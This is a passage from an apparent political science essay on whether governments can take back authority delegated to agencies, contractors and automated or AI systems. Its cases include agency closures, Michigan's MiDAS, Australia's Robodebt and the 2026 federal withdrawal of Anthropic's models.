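The sunset clause is the legal device that survives best. It ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A President who wants to keep the power has to win a vote in each chamber, and either chamber can end it by doing nothing. The table compares what it takes to stop a President who wants to keep a power, assuming every member votes.

| Arrangement | What it takes to stop the President |
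|---|---|
| No special clause | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Legislative veto by both chambers (before 1983) | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| Legislative veto by either chamber (before 1983) | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Sunset clause, after the date has passed | Either chamber declines to renew |

The legislative vetoes in the table stop only a particular use of the power. Similarly, some sunset clauses end only each use of a power, while others end the power itself. Section 122 is of the first, weaker type, because its 150-day limit applied to Trump's tariff but later Presidents can still use the section. A time limit also has to work automatically. Diedrich contrasts section 122 with the National Emergencies Act, under which Congress can end an emergency only by a resolution that the President may veto, as Trump did in 2019.

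In the Volden example, a sunset clause would have removed the President's advantage. If the limit of 8 expired when *b* rose to 6, Congress could offer a new limit of 4, and the President would have to accept it or have no discretion. But an agent with several sources of authority can use another when one expires, as Trump did with tariffs. Legislatures may also renew powers out of habit, especially if nobody has prepared to do without them.

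Regular funding can serve a similar purpose. If a programme needs new money each year, Congress can end it by declining to provide the money, and the president can't restore the money with a veto. Diedrich notes that this doesn't work well on powers that pay for themselves. Tariffs, for example, bring in revenue, and some agencies charge fees.

As a milder check, Congress can require an agency to report its plans and then wait, perhaps 30 or 45 days, before acting. During that time, Congress can object informally or pass a law. The Supreme Court has approved such delays, but they only give Congress notice. If the President supports the plan and vetoes a law against it, Congress still needs two thirds of each house to override the veto.

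### Who could block a retreat from AI?

Applying this to AI is an inference. An AI model holds no veto, so a government that uses one looks more like Gorsuch's private principal, who can withdraw an agent's authority when the agent oversteps. A ministry that comes to distrust software it chose to use can usually switch it off without asking a legislature. The legal ratchet therefore depends on who backs the system.

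The executive could stop a legislature from taking power back. Suppose an American agency uses AI to decide benefit claims, and the President likes how strict the system is but Congress doesn't. The system's divergence is zero for the President and 6 for Congress. If Congress passes a bill to narrow the system's discretion and the President vetoes it, Congress needs 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him. The veto protects the system as it would any other tool of the President's policy. If the President also disliked the system, it would lose that protection, however capable it was.

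This obstacle is much lower in a parliamentary country. New Zealand's Parliament could repeal its 2026 law on automated benefit decisions by a simple majority rather than two thirds, and no President could refuse to sign. But the government that runs the ministry normally also leads the majority in Parliament, so a parliament may have to wait until the government changes its mind or loses power.

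A contract with a supplier could also keep a ministry from taking power back. It can require the ministry to pay for years of service it no longer wants, or leave the supplier holding records the ministry needs. These terms seldom forbid a retreat, but they can make it too expensive. In the earlier example, a ministry that had set the limit at 8 gained only 3.7 by cutting it to 4, so a penalty above 3.7 would be enough to keep the system's powers as they were.

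The law can slow a replacement too. In the United States, a company that loses a competition for a federal contract can protest to a congressional office, which has 100 days to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency must usually stop work on the new contract in the meantime, but it can go ahead sooner if the need is pressing. An AI supplier that lost its contract to a rival could use this process to delay the change. The process would be much less useful to the supplier if the agency gave the work back to its own staff, because there would be no competition to protest.

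Courts might apply Gorsuch's reasoning to AI by refusing to read an old, vague law as permission to let software make important decisions. Officials would then have to ask the legislature first. This would not stop delegation under a law like New Zealand's, which expressly allows an automated system to make decisions.

A legislature could add a sunset clause to such a law, so that a ministry had to justify its AI system every few years. This should work better than hoping for a repeal, but only if people can still do the job. Suppose the system has *b* = 6 and a limit of 8 when its authority comes up for renewal. If the ministry's own staff have kept their skills and *R* is still 10, letting the authority lapse would add 8 to the ministry's loss, so the threat is fairly believable. If the staff have gone and *R* has risen to 14, a lapse would add almost 40, so the legislature would almost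 certainly renew the authority even though it could legally refuse.

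## How often governments have taken delegated authority back

Legal obstacles help explain why it is hard for governments to take power back. To measure how often they manage it, political scientists have mostly counted agency closures, because a closure usually leaves a date and a paper record. Others have counted how often local governments take services back from contractors. Governments reverse delegations fairly often, though many of the reversals only move authority from one agent to another.

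### Counting closed agencies

Many scholars long thought that government agencies hardly ever closed. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman checked whether 175 agencies that existed within American executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Only 27, or 15 percent, had disappeared, a risk of about 0.3 percent a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, multilateral and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. (Lewis prints 62 percent, but *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly gives the correct figure.) His data contain 6,550 agency-years, one for each year that each agency existed, so about 3.8 percent of agencies ended per year on average, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

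Much of the gap comes from which agencies each of them counted. Kaufman counted the 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so an agency founded in 1933 and closed in 1943 is missing from his data. Such agencies were common. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced the 63 federal organisations created under the New Deal during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half ended within 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007.

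Kaufman also covered only agencies inside executive departments. Lewis suggests that these may be unusually durable, but among the New Deal organisations, those inside a cabinet department lasted an average of 21 years, compared with 32 for the rest. Boin and colleagues may have a better explanation, which is that many of Kaufman's agencies performed core state functions that no government could easily drop.

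The higher estimates seem closer to the truth for modern agencies. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die and found the highest average rate among American federal bodies, having expected it among private firms.

### What counts as an ending

Researchers also disagree about what it means for an agency to end. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compared twelve studies published since 2000 and found two broad approaches. Scholars who study political control tend to count most changes that politicians impose as endings. Some include a change of name, as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic security service "air traffic control" in 1998. Scholars who study agencies as institutions say an agency has ended only if it disappears in every form, and they treat mergers and moves as survival.

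Two British studies use definitions of an ending at the broad end of this range. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) count a change of name as an ending. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies, which are units of a ministry with their own chief executives and performance targets, in *The Politics of Agency Death*. They ignore changes of name but count the end of an agency's governance structure, meaning its managers' defined roles and how they answer to ministers.

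| Study | Organisations | What counts as an ending | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 American agencies, 1923 to 1973 | The agency no longer has a continuous boundary of its own | 15% |
| Lewis | 426 American agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition with all functions, or a new name, location and function together | 59% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations, followed to 2007 | Abolition, merger or split | 75% |
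| Greasley and Hanretty | British public bodies, over 23 years | Abolition, merger, reorganisation or new name | 58% |
| James and colleagues | 153 British executive agencies, 1989 to 2012 | End of the governance structure | 71% |

The periods differ as well as the definitions. Britain ended 71 percent of its executive agencies in 23 years, while the American government took more than 70 years to end 75 percent of the New Deal organisations. Kuipers and colleagues adjust for this by dividing each share by the number of years, which gives 3.1 percent a year for the British agencies and 1.0 percent for the New Deal ones. This understates an agency's yearly risk of being ended, because many agencies existed for only part of the period. Counting only the years in which each New Deal organisation existed gives about 2.5 percent a year.

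Closing an agency need not end the power it held, so none of these percentages measures how often governments take authority back. Lewis notes that the government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it, and that another agency usually takes it over. Three closures from the mid-1990s had different effects. The Bureau of Mines lost most of its functions along with its staff. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the Geological Survey. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, and created a new board to do its remaining work.

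Closing an agency can even weaken the principal. In 1995 Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology. By inference from the spatial model, this probably raised *R*, because it left Congress with fewer experts of its own to counter those in the executive agencies.

Lewis reports that the total number of agencies rose steadily after 1946, although only 175 of the 426 he followed still existed at the end of the study, so a government can close agencies often and still delegate more each decade.

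Counts of agency closures also miss less visible retreats, such as the added constraints that account for most of the decline in discretion that Epstein and O'Halloran measured. They would exclude the tariff ruling as well, because it took a power away from the President but closed no agency.

### Services brought back in-house

Retreat is easier to measure when governments have contracted work to private firms. If a town ends a rubbish collection contract and has its own staff do the work again, it has clearly taken the task back.

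The International City/County Management Association surveys American local governments every five years, and researchers can compare a government's answers in successive surveys to see which services it contracted out or took back. Between 1992 and 1997, new contracting out made up 18 percent of all service delivery, and contracting back in made up 11 percent. Between 1997 and 2002, new contracting out fell to 12 percent and contracting back in rose to 18 percent. In *Insourcing and outsourcing*, Warner and Hefetz (2012) found that the two flows were roughly equal between 2002 and 2007.

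Contracting grew by about seven points in the first period and shrank by about six in the second, which is not the pattern a ratchet would produce. Its level barely changed over the decade, although many services moved. About seven in ten stayed where they were in each period. Warner and Hefetz interpret the movement as practical experimentation by managers. They also recommend that a government keep some capacity to provide a service itself, perhaps by using public and private providers side by side, so that it can step in if a contract fails.

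Reversals have become less common since. In Warner and Aldag's *Results of ICMA's 2017 Alternative Service Delivery Survey* (2018), 14 percent of local governments reported bringing contracted services back in-house, down from 18 percent in 2012. These figures count governments instead of services, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The 329 governments that gave reasons could choose more than one:

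| Reason for bringing a service back | Share of governments |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory quality | 54% |
| Insufficient savings | 46% |
| Improved efficiency in local government | 34% |
| Successful proposal by the government's own staff | 22% |
| Strong political support | 21% |
| Lack of competing private bidders | 13% |
| Problems monitoring the contract | 12% |
| Problems with the contract's specifications | 7% |

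Reversals may have fallen because contracts had improved or because governments were checking them less. The share of governments that evaluated their private contracts fell from 47 percent in 2002 to 25 percent in 2017, and among those that did, the most common method was monitoring citizens' complaints. Interest in new contracts had also declined, which would eventually leave fewer to reverse.

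Dutch municipalities have changed how they provide services even more often. Gradus, Schoute and Budding (2019), in *Remunicipalization in the Netherlands*, examined twelve services between 2010 and 2018 and found a change in about 41 percent of their observations. Of these changes, 54 percent were towards outside providers and 46 percent towards the municipality itself. Services that needed specialised assets were less likely to change in either direction, as one would expect if dependence makes an arrangement harder to leave.

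Worldwide figures are much rougher. *The Future is Public*, from the Transnational Institute, a group that campaigns for public services, lists 924 services that returned to public hands, but there is no total number of privatised services to compare this with. Albalate, Bel and Reeves, in *Extent and dynamics of the remunicipalisation of public services*, used a later database that the institute helped to build and concluded that the movement back to public hands was "more of a hype than a trend". Returns increased sharply from 2009, when the financial crisis put many contractors under strain, and kept growing until 2016. By 2023 they were back to about the level of the early 2000s.

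Some of these returns only replaced one delegate with another. Albalate and colleagues describe research on French urban transport, where outside operators run about 90 percent of networks. Of the networks that left private management, 80 percent went to companies owned by local governments, so those governments still delegated the service to a separate company. In every case the researchers examined, officials cited the end of the operator's contract as one of the triggers, so the expiring contract worked much like a sunset clause.

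This is fairly indirect evidence about delegated decisions, because a contractor that empties bins or runs buses has some discretion, but much less than an agency that decides who may fly a route or sets a country's interest rates.

### The end of airline regulation

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board had wide discretion to decide which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy found that passengers on flights within California and Texas, which the board did not regulate, often paid about half as much as interstate passengers to fly a similar distance.

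President Jimmy Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to chair the board in 1977. Under Kahn, the board began to approve more discount fares and new routes while the old law was still in force. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The Act ended the board's power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later. The board closed at the start of 1985, about ten years after the hearings and just over six years after the Act was passed.

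Most of the board's authority passed to the airlines, which now choose their own domestic routes and fares. The Department of Transportation took over most of the rest, including international routes and subsidies for flights to small towns. Congress took back the board's power but didn't start setting fares itself.

Several things made this retreat easier than most. The President wanted the law, so Congress didn't have to override a veto, and it could phase out the powers over several years. The board also seems to have had few effective defenders. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four...* compares three bodies that Congress abolished, including the board, with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived. It attributes the difference partly to the strength of the network of organisations around each agency.

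By the time Congress acted, the board's own chairman agreed with it, so divergence was probably lower than it had been for years. Distrust of the agent therefore probably doesn't explain the retreat. Instead, the belief that anybody needed to set fares had weakened. The spatial model can't account for this change, because it assumes that someone must always correct the shocks.

Counting closures can also miss earlier declines in an agency's power. A researcher would record a single ending in 1985, although the board had lost its main powers two or three years earlier and had begun using them less before that.

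### Hungary's central bank

The Hungarian government gained control of its central bank without closing it or taking away its powers. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010. The bank's governor, András Simor, had taken office under a Socialist-led government, and his term ran until March 2013. He kept interest rates higher than the new government wanted.

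Hungary's government cut the pay of the central bank governor, András Simor, by about three quarters in 2010, but he stayed. Parliament then changed how the country chose the outside members of the seven-person council that sets interest rates, and in March 2011 a parliamentary committee filled four of the seats. In August 2012 the new members outvoted Simor and his deputies and began to cut rates. When Simor's term ended, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's economy minister, György Matolcsy, became governor.

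The takeover lasted just under three years. Another law at the end of 2011 would have given the government more influence, but the European Commission began legal action against it. Hungary, which was also seeking a loan from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, amended the law in 2012.

Abbott and colleagues rightly treat Hungary as a case of a principal regaining control, but this happened through the replacement of the people running the central bank, which kept its power to set interest rates. With an ally in charge, the bank also took over the supervision of financial firms in October 2013. The ally principle predicts this expansion, although countries sometimes give both jobs to the central bank for other reasons.

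Replacement did not permanently end disagreement with the government, and by late 2022 Matolcsy was publicly criticising its price caps. A study of agency closures would record only one event from this history, the end of the separate financial supervisor.

### The dismantling of USAID

In 2025 President Trump dismantled the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which Congress had established by law. USAID ran most of the country's foreign aid and had a workforce of more than 10,000. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Two weeks later the administration shut staff out of the agency's headquarters, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became its acting head.

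On 10 March Rubio announced that the administration was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programmes. That month a federal judge found that the dismantling of the agency probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court allowed it to continue. On 1 July the State Department took over the remaining programmes and USAID stopped running aid. The change took less than six months, compared with more than six years for the airline board.

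The State Department gained authority over the surviving programmes, but nobody gained authority over the cancelled ones because there was no longer any aid to manage. Congress agreed in July to withdraw about $8 billion in foreign aid funds, but it had not repealed the 1998 law that established USAID as a separate agency. At the end of August, USAID still existed in law but had almost no staff, and Rubio put the White House budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of closing it down.

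A change of president triggered this retreat from an agent whose aims Trump rejected. For Congress, it looks more like a growth in delegation, because Congress had chosen to give this work to a separate agency and the executive undid that choice before asking for partial approval. A later president who wanted the agency back would have to rebuild it, since the people who knew how to do the work have found other jobs.

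### Does divergence predict reversal?

If distrust drives reversals, agencies should be most at risk when the people in power have different aims from the people who created them. Lewis found some evidence of this. In any given year, an agency's risk of ending was about 67 percent higher if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it began.

The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and about half as high for agencies created by law rather than by executive order. Both results fit the retrieval problem, because an agency's supporters are more likely to control a branch that can protect it under divided government. The effect was largest when full control passed from one party to the other. Agencies from the earlier period were then about 25 percent less likely to last 30 years.

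Other studies give less support to the idea that distrust is the main reason. Kuipers and colleagues reviewed twelve studies. Eight tested whether political turnover shortened agencies' lives, and six of those found that it did. Five tested whether agencies were at risk under leaders whose politics differed from their creators', and only two found an effect. New leaders seem to reorganise many of the agencies they inherit, including those their own allies created.

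Of the New Deal organisations that ended, 83 percent did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Ronald Reagan promised to cut bureaucracy but abolished none of the survivors. Some of the organisations probably ended because they had finished their work. The eight that provided emergency relief lasted eight years on average, while the others lasted 31.

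James and colleagues had a separate measure of how well each agency did its job, which was whether it met its targets. British ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. But agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. James and colleagues conclude that ministers closed agencies to make their mark. Targets may not capture everything a minister wants, so this doesn't rule out that agencies diverged from ministers' wishes in other ways, but it still counts somewhat against the retreat view.

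Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the risk of closure is highest about five years after an agency starts work. This is consistent with legislators needing a few years to learn how an agency performs. They also found that closures are less likely when deficits are high. A government short of money may put off closing an agency because doing so costs money at first.

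The contracting surveys come closest to measuring divergence in outcomes. Poor quality, one form of divergence, was the most common reason governments gave for taking a service back. But only governments that had already taken a service back were asked for their reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many others were just as unhappy with their contractors and kept them.

Larger, professionally managed local governments with more capacity to provide services were also more likely to take them back, which fits the argument about atrophy. Debt and financial stress had no clear effect.

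We can only infer that these patterns carry over to AI, but if they do, a ministry would be more likely to drop a system when the minister changes or the contract ends than when the system's error rate rises. It could drop a good system because a previous minister had bought it, or keep a bad one for years if the same minister stayed in office, the contract had no early end date, and the ministry had nobody left who could decide the claims.

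## What happened when governments withdrew automated decision systems

Governments were cancelling automated systems in welfare, policing and child protection well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. These cases are closer to delegation to AI than agency closures or rubbish contracts, because the agent was software. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. It counts any technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making, so the list includes systems that follow simple rules as well as AI.

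### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden and colleagues searched mostly between February and September 2020. They asked researchers and campaigners in each country for examples, and looked through news stories, government documents and websites. They found 33 systems in North America, 21 in Europe (10 of them in the United Kingdom) and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Thirty-two of the systems concerned policing and law, and 12 concerned welfare, mostly benefit fraud detection.

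Only 31 of the 61 cases were clearly retreats, in which governments stopped a system they had put into use. They stopped another 9 systems after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition. A ban before use prevents delegation rather than reversing it. But some police forces may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers, so a few of these bans may have been retreats.

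Most systems had more than one recorded reason for cancellation:

| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
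| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Governments often gave up systems that did not do their job, which supports the retreat view. But officials seldom seem to have concluded on their own that a system was failing. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of an official review or a legal challenge. In many cases journalists were the first to tell the public that a system existed.

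The German state of Baden-Württemberg is an exception. It invited independent researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, during its trial, and their review informed the state's decision not to continue. This was police-patrol oversight, and it took place before officers relied on the software, when the system was easiest to drop.

Redden and colleagues also studied twelve cases in detail. Judging by the years they list, the nine systems that agencies had used or tried in those cases lasted 2 to 11 years, with a median of 4. Troubled systems probably survive longer than these figures suggest, because the list includes only systems cancelled by 2020.

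The study cannot show how common cancellation was. Most governments published no register of their automated systems, so nobody knew how many there were. Experts are also more likely to remember a scandal than a system that an office quietly stopped using.

### Fraud detection in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began letting software decide fraud cases as part of a $47 million system called MiDAS. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) reported complaints in July 2015 that the software was accusing innocent people without any human oversight. The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August, after 22 months. The first warnings must have come before Kruth's report, since clearing one's name could take many months and a hearing before a judge.

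Michigan later acknowledged that 93 percent of the fraud findings the system made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false. According to Government Technology, about 40,000 people were falsely accused, and the agency took money from their wages and tax refunds.

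Michigan kept MiDAS, its automated unemployment system, but narrowed its discretion. A 2017 settlement made the end of automatic decisions binding, according to WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017). MiDAS was still running in 2021, and Bridge Michigan reported that staff now had to review every accusation of fraud. In *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a successor, UFACTS, which it hoped to have working by 2025. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement to compensate about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

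This is close to what the spatial model predicts. After finding that its software diverged badly, the agency stopped using it for the decisions that did the most harm and kept using it for the rest. A count of systems switched off would include the later replacement but not this retreat.

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted longer, and its ministers had plenty of warning. The scheme compared the income people reported while on benefits with their average fortnightly earnings over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. The scheme would therefore treat her as overpaid, and she would have to prove otherwise.

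By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023. The government kept it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

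About three years passed between loud public warnings about Robodebt and its withdrawal. In the statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia blamed earlier ministers for dismissing or ignoring concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts. The Prime Minister came from the rival party and had a strong reason to stress their guilt, but the inquiry's dates support the claim of delay. The Prime Minister also said the scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful.

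Robodebt is hard to reconcile with the retreat view because the principal did not lack information. One explanation is that the scheme was much closer to what ministers wanted than to what the law allowed. A minister who wants to recover money may be slow to see a fault in software that finds too many debts. If so, the court corrected the minister as well as the software, much as the Supreme Court corrected the President over his tariffs. The government also withdrew only one method and left automation in place elsewhere, including the software that later cancelled job seekers' payments unlawfully.

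The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment had a fraud detection system called SyRI, which Redden and colleagues date from 2014 to 2020. It ended after a ruling that it violated human rights. A government can answer complaints about errors by promising a more accurate version, but greater accuracy would not necessarily have met the human rights objection.

All three systems looked for fraud, which is probably not a coincidence. False accusations raise alarms but wrongful approvals seldom do, as with complaints about benefits. The cancellations may therefore show how governments respond to software that is too harsh, but little about how they respond to software that is too lenient.

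### Welfare systems in 2026

British and New Zealand governments have continued to automate welfare despite this history. In November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to pick which universal credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department said staff would make all the decisions, but choosing which claims to review is itself a decision. The article also mentions concerns about bias and stress for claimants.

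Ten days earlier, the same government had reportedly dropped another anti-fraud measure, a plan to let officials see the savings of people claiming universal credit (Lynch, 2026, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*). This mostly doesn't count as a retreat from delegation, because the plan had not taken effect and would have given officials information rather than letting software make decisions.

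The British test starts with roughly the arrangement Michigan ended up with, in which software selects cases and people decide them. That division may be a stable compromise, but it may be weak if staff come to approve whatever the software selects.

A New Zealand law passed in 2025, separate from the one Parliament passed in 2026, requires yearly checks that people on certain payments still qualify. According to the bill's explanatory note, automated decisions would handle parts of these reviews and free up frontline staff. The law took effect in March 2026. By August the ministry had confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some people's payments, which it blamed on staff being unable to keep up with the paperwork, News Wire reported in *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). Thousands of pensioners and veterans had also missed a winter energy payment because it was not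 on the list of payments protected from suspension.

The prime minister and the responsible minister had both recently assured Parliament that no benefits had been cut, so they seem to have learned of the problem late. If they blame slow staff, the obvious remedy is more automation, but if they blame the volume of reviews or a badly drafted list, the remedy is to change the law. Delegation could ratchet up through the first diagnosis, with each failure of a partly automated process becoming a reason to automate the rest. It isn't yet clear which remedy New Zealand will choose.

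### The American ban on Anthropic

The largest government withdrawal of AI so far began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) describes the order as the climax of an unusually public clash over AI safeguards. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to remove limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

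The Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services stopped using Anthropic's products three days after the order, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026).

The State Department, for example, kept its internal chatbot, StateChat, but replaced the underlying model. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the department switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the cutoff for the chatbot's information back from June 2025 to May 2024. The department changed agents but delegated about as much as before.

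Some agencies may have retreated a little. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that uses ranging from coding help to workflow automation faced being changed or retired, and that only some agencies were bringing in other providers. Where an office dropped a use without finding a substitute, people took the work back or it went undone.

On 26 March a federal court in California paused the order, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, made Anthropic's models available again (GSA, 2026). In August the same court blocked the government-wide ban and struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds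 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). By then FedScoop was reporting that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide deals.

The Pentagon took far longer than the State Department to stop using Claude. Replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of BBC reporting, says it missed that date because Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, a platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, a little over seven months after the order.

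The Pentagon did not reduce its use of AI overall. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), published in September, described the migration alongside early deployments of other frontier models tuned for military use. The Pentagon also expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the same months. In October it launched a pilot that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

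The government therefore mainly replaced a supplier it disagreed with, choosing others closer to its own views. This fits one half of the ally principle, that principals prefer agents who share their views, but doesn't support the other half, that distrust reduces the amount delegated. If anything, the government wanted the freedom to delegate more than Anthropic would allow. The Pentagon saw an AI system as diverging from its wishes when the system refused a task, and the appeals court's majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

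### Growth in the federal government's use of AI

American agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, which supply the totals that Redden and colleagues lacked. The lists leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and they include projects still in development. They contain 3,611 uses for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) compares this with 1,757 the year before, a rise of 105 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller rise, which matches the 2024 total of 2,133 that ExecutiveGov reports. The 2,133 figure seems safer to use because it fits the shares in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

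| Reported uses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All listed agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| All except NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 |
| Uses that agencies classed as higher-risk | 351 | 445 |

Part of this growth comes from better reporting. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425 because it began to include research projects, and the agency said that its use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total still grew by about half. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that uses at 11 agencies had already nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, and that those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

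Agencies also listed about 325 uses as retired, roughly 9 percent of the 2025 total. The list still grew by 1,478, so agencies added at least four uses for each one they retired, or at least three if we leave out NASA. In local government contracting, by contrast, governments at times brought services back in-house about as often as they contracted new ones out.

The Department of Veterans Affairs retired many of its AI uses even as the total grew. It retired 72 of the uses on its 2024 list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). That was almost a third of the 229 it had reported. MeriTalk's figures imply that 295 uses were still active or in development in 2025, so a researcher who interviewed only the teams behind the retired uses would have wrongly concluded that the department was retreating from AI.

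These retirements are weak evidence of distrust. The department defines a retired use as one whose "development and/or use has since been discontinued", which includes projects dropped before they were used to make any decisions. An office might also drop a tool because a newer one does the same job, its funding ended or a commercial chatbot made it unnecessary.

A rule that took effect in April 2026 put more direct pressure on agencies to retreat by requiring them to stop any "high-impact" use that did not meet minimum safeguards. Brookings had found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Around the deadline, several agencies added detail to their lists of uses, and some removed the high-impact label from some uses. FedScoop counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were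 not.

The definition of high-impact AI makes it fairly easy for an agency to keep a system by describing its use differently. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision, while the previous administration's rules also covered AI that significantly influenced one. Of the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their higher-risk status and 8 gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of these changes may be accurate, but an agency with this option has less need to narrow what the system does.

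The lists don't measure discretion, either. A chatbot on ten thousand desks and a small research tool each count as one use. A benefits system that moved from advising staff to deciding claims would still count as one, even though it had much more discretion. Among uses for which agencies reported a stage, nearly 60 percent were at the pilot stage or earlier. The figures show that federal agencies are trying AI in many more places, but they can't establish a ratchet, because the models have kept improving and the reasons to delegate have not yet weakened.

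### Simple rules and newer AI

Most of the older systems applied fixed rules, matched records or calculated scores, so extending their history to newer AI is an inference. In the spatial model, simple systems should be the easiest to withdraw. Officials could have worked out the results of Robodebt's averaging themselves, so *R* was close to zero. The best limit, *R* − *b*, then falls to zero as soon as the system diverges at all. Yet the scheme continued through about three years of public criticism.

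The delay more likely came from the money the scheme seemed to recover, the staff time it saved and the embarrassment of admitting a mistake. Dependence on superior knowledge can't explain it. The same three reasons could also delay the withdrawal of a more capable system, and governments would depend on that system's knowledge as well. On this reasoning, they would withdraw newer AI more slowly than they withdrew Robodebt.

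The systems' simplicity also helped the people who challenged them. Anyone with payslips could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong, and a court could rule on the method without examining hundreds of thousands of cases. Brookings notes that when an AI system suggests denying a benefit, the reasoning may be harder to explain or reproduce. Better testing could partly make up for this difficulty, but claimants and journalists would need access to the tests.

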